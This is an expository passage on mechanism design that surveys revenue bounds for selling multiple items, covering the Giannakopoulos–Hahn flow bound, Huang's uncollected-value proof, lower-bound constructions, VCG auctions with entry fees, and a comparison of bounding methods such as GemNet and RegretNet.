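Giannakopoulos and Hahn treat the search for the worst prior as an optimization problem whose variables are the prior, the auction, and the ratio of the auction's revenue to the revenue from separate prices. The problem isn't linear, because it multiplies probabilities by payments, but it still has a similar dual, called a Lagrangian dual. For any fixed prior, a flow again makes the payments cancel, which leaves an upper bound on the ratio. A recipe that produces a flow for every prior therefore bounds the ratio for all of them.

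Their recipe chooses a cap $c_j$ for each item. At each type, it finds the item whose value exceeds its cap by the most, and sends the type's probability downward one grid step at a time in that item's value. It also adds cycles between neighboring values, which play the role of ironing. Let $X_j$ be the buyer's value for item j, let $r_j$ be the best revenue from selling that item alone, and let $Y_j$ be the larger of $X_j-c_j$ and 0. The flow then shows that

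$$\text{optimal revenue}\;\le\;\sum_j\max\big\{r_j,\ \mathbb E[\min(X_j,c_j)]\big\}+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_jY_j-\max_jY_j\Big].$$

The last term leaves out the item with the largest excess, so it counts only types who value at least two items above their caps.

For the buyer who values each of two items at 1 or 2 with equal probability, setting both caps to 1 makes the bound exact. Each item's best revenue is 1 and its capped value is always 1, so the first sum is 2. The last term is the probability that both items are worth 2, which is 1/4. The total is 9/4, the optimal revenue. With caps of 0, the bound would be 13/4, which is more than the pair's average value of 3.

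To compare the optimum with simple auctions, Giannakopoulos and Hahn choose caps at which the average capped value of each item equals $r_j$. The first sum is then S, the revenue from separate prices. The revenue B from the best bundle price helps to limit the last term. If the buyer valued some item above u with probability more than B/u, a bundle price of u would earn more than B, which is impossible. Similarly, she can't value item j above u with probability more than $r_j/u$. From these limits on high values, they derive

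$$\text{optimal revenue}\;\le\;\tfrac76S+\tfrac43B\;\le\;2.5\,\max\{S,B\}.$$

Giannakopoulos and Hahn used language models to help tune the numbers in this proof. The models also produced slightly better bounds, which they left out because the arguments were more obscure and added no insight, so 2.5 can probably be improved.

### A proof from uncollected value

Huang's proof uses no dual. A buyer's total value consists of her payment, her utility and the value of whatever she doesn't receive. The seller collects only the payment, and Huang shows that truthfulness forces her to leave more uncollected when total value varies more. For independent items, this leads to

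$$\text{optimal revenue}\;\le\;S+\frac{\pi^2}{6}B.$$

The result is stronger if each item's prior is regular, which means that the revenue from selling it alone is a concave function of the probability of sale. Selling only the bundle then earns at least half the optimum, and a second-price auction of the bundle with two buyers earns at least as much as the best auction for one buyer. For two items with uniform values between 0 and 1, the second-price auction earns 0.767 and the best auction for one buyer earns 0.549. The seller can run the second-price auction without knowing the prior, so finding one more buyer can be worth more than computing an optimal menu.

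### Why the factor is more than 2

The two examples of bad performance can be combined. Suppose one group of items is best sold separately and earns 1, while another group earns almost 1 as a bundle but very little separately. Selling each group in the better way would earn about 2, but for suitable priors, separate prices and a grand bundle each earn only about 1. Rubinstein used this idea in 2016 to show that the factor is at least 2.

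Huang raised the lower bound to 2.11 with a menu that prices three separate bundles. Giannakopoulos and Hahn raised it to 2.19 by selling the first group more cleverly. Their group has 3,000 items, most of which are worthless to any given buyer:

| Number of items | Chance that an item has value | Range of positive values | Item price after the entry fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24% | 1/8 to 7 | 0 |
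| 1,000 | 0.095% | 1 to 8 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0225% | 15 to 22 | 15 |

The seller earns 4.625 by selling these items separately, but can earn more than 5.505 by charging an entry fee of 7 and then the prices in the last column. The second group has a huge number of small items that are together worth almost exactly 4.625, and the seller can earn close to that by bundling them. In total, the seller earns more than 10.13. With either separate prices or the grand bundle, the seller earns no more than about 4.625, so the ratio is above 2.19. The better auction is deterministic, so the gap doesn't depend on lotteries.

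### Several buyers without a list of types

With several buyers, the counterpart of selling the grand bundle is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction with entry fees. For additive buyers, a VCG auction is a separate second-price auction for each item. To take part, each buyer must agree to pay a fee that may depend on her rivals' reports.

Suppose the highest rival reports for two items are 3 and 5, and a buyer values the items at 6 and 7. Buying both at these prices would gain her 3 + 2 = 5 before the entry fee. If the fee is 4, she accepts and pays 12 in total. If it is 6, she declines, and the seller keeps the items she would have won. Her report affects neither the fee nor the prices, so the auction is DSIC. With only one buyer, there are no rival reports and every item costs 0 after entry, so the fee is a price for the grand bundle.

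The better of this auction and selling the items separately earns a constant fraction of the optimal revenue when all values are independent. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) credits this guarantee to Yao and to Cai, Devanur and Weinberg. Cai, Devanur and Weinberg put the fraction at one eighth or more of the best BIC auction's revenue.

The seller can set the fees without listing every type. A buyer's gain at given prices is a sum of independent amounts, one for each item, and the seller can draw values from the prior to estimate how often the buyer would accept any proposed fee. The same method works for choosing a bundle price for one buyer, although finding the exact best price is #P-hard.

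Cai, Oikonomou and Zhao (2022), in *Computing Simple Mechanisms*, extend such algorithms to buyers with XOS valuations, who value a set of items at the highest of several additive valuations. This class includes additive and unit-demand buyers. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the numbers of buyers and items, and the auction it computes earns a constant fraction of the optimal revenue if the items are independent. The auction either posts prices for the items or combines posted prices with entry fees.

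To search for the prices, the algorithm replaces the reduced form with a shorter list, the marginal reduced form. For each buyer, item and value, this list records the probability that the buyer has that value for the item and wins it, regardless of her values for the other items. With three buyers, thirty items and two values per item, the list has 180 numbers, whereas the ordinary reduced form has an entry for each item and each of a buyer's 2³⁰ types. The shorter list doesn't contain enough information to check truthfulness exactly, which is one reason the algorithm produces a simple auction that guarantees only a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

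### Combining bounds and auctions

These methods prove different things, and their numbers aren't directly comparable.

| Method | Priors covered | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Network flow with lifting | one uniform prior at a time | an upper bound on DSIC revenue |
| GemNet | one prior at a time | a truthful auction, and so a lower bound on the optimum |
| RegretNet | one prior at a time | neither bound, since buyers may gain by lying |
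| Better of separate prices and the bundle | all independent items, one buyer | a truthful auction with at least 40% of the optimum |
| Better of separate sale and VCG with entry fees | all independent items, several buyers | a truthful auction with at least one eighth of the optimum |

A mechanism can earn a much larger fraction of the optimal revenue on a particular prior than its worst-case guarantee. For one buyer and two uniform items, the best bundle price is about 0.816 and earns 0.544. The general guarantee is only 40 percent of the optimum, but the lifted upper bound of 0.552 proves that this price earns at least 98.6 percent.

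With two buyers, running Myerson's auction separately for each item, with a reserve price of 1/2, earns 5/6, or about 0.833. Since no DSIC auction earns more than 0.892, the separate auctions earn at least 93 percent of the optimal DSIC revenue. GemNet's menus earn at least 98.2 percent, but their rules are much more complicated.
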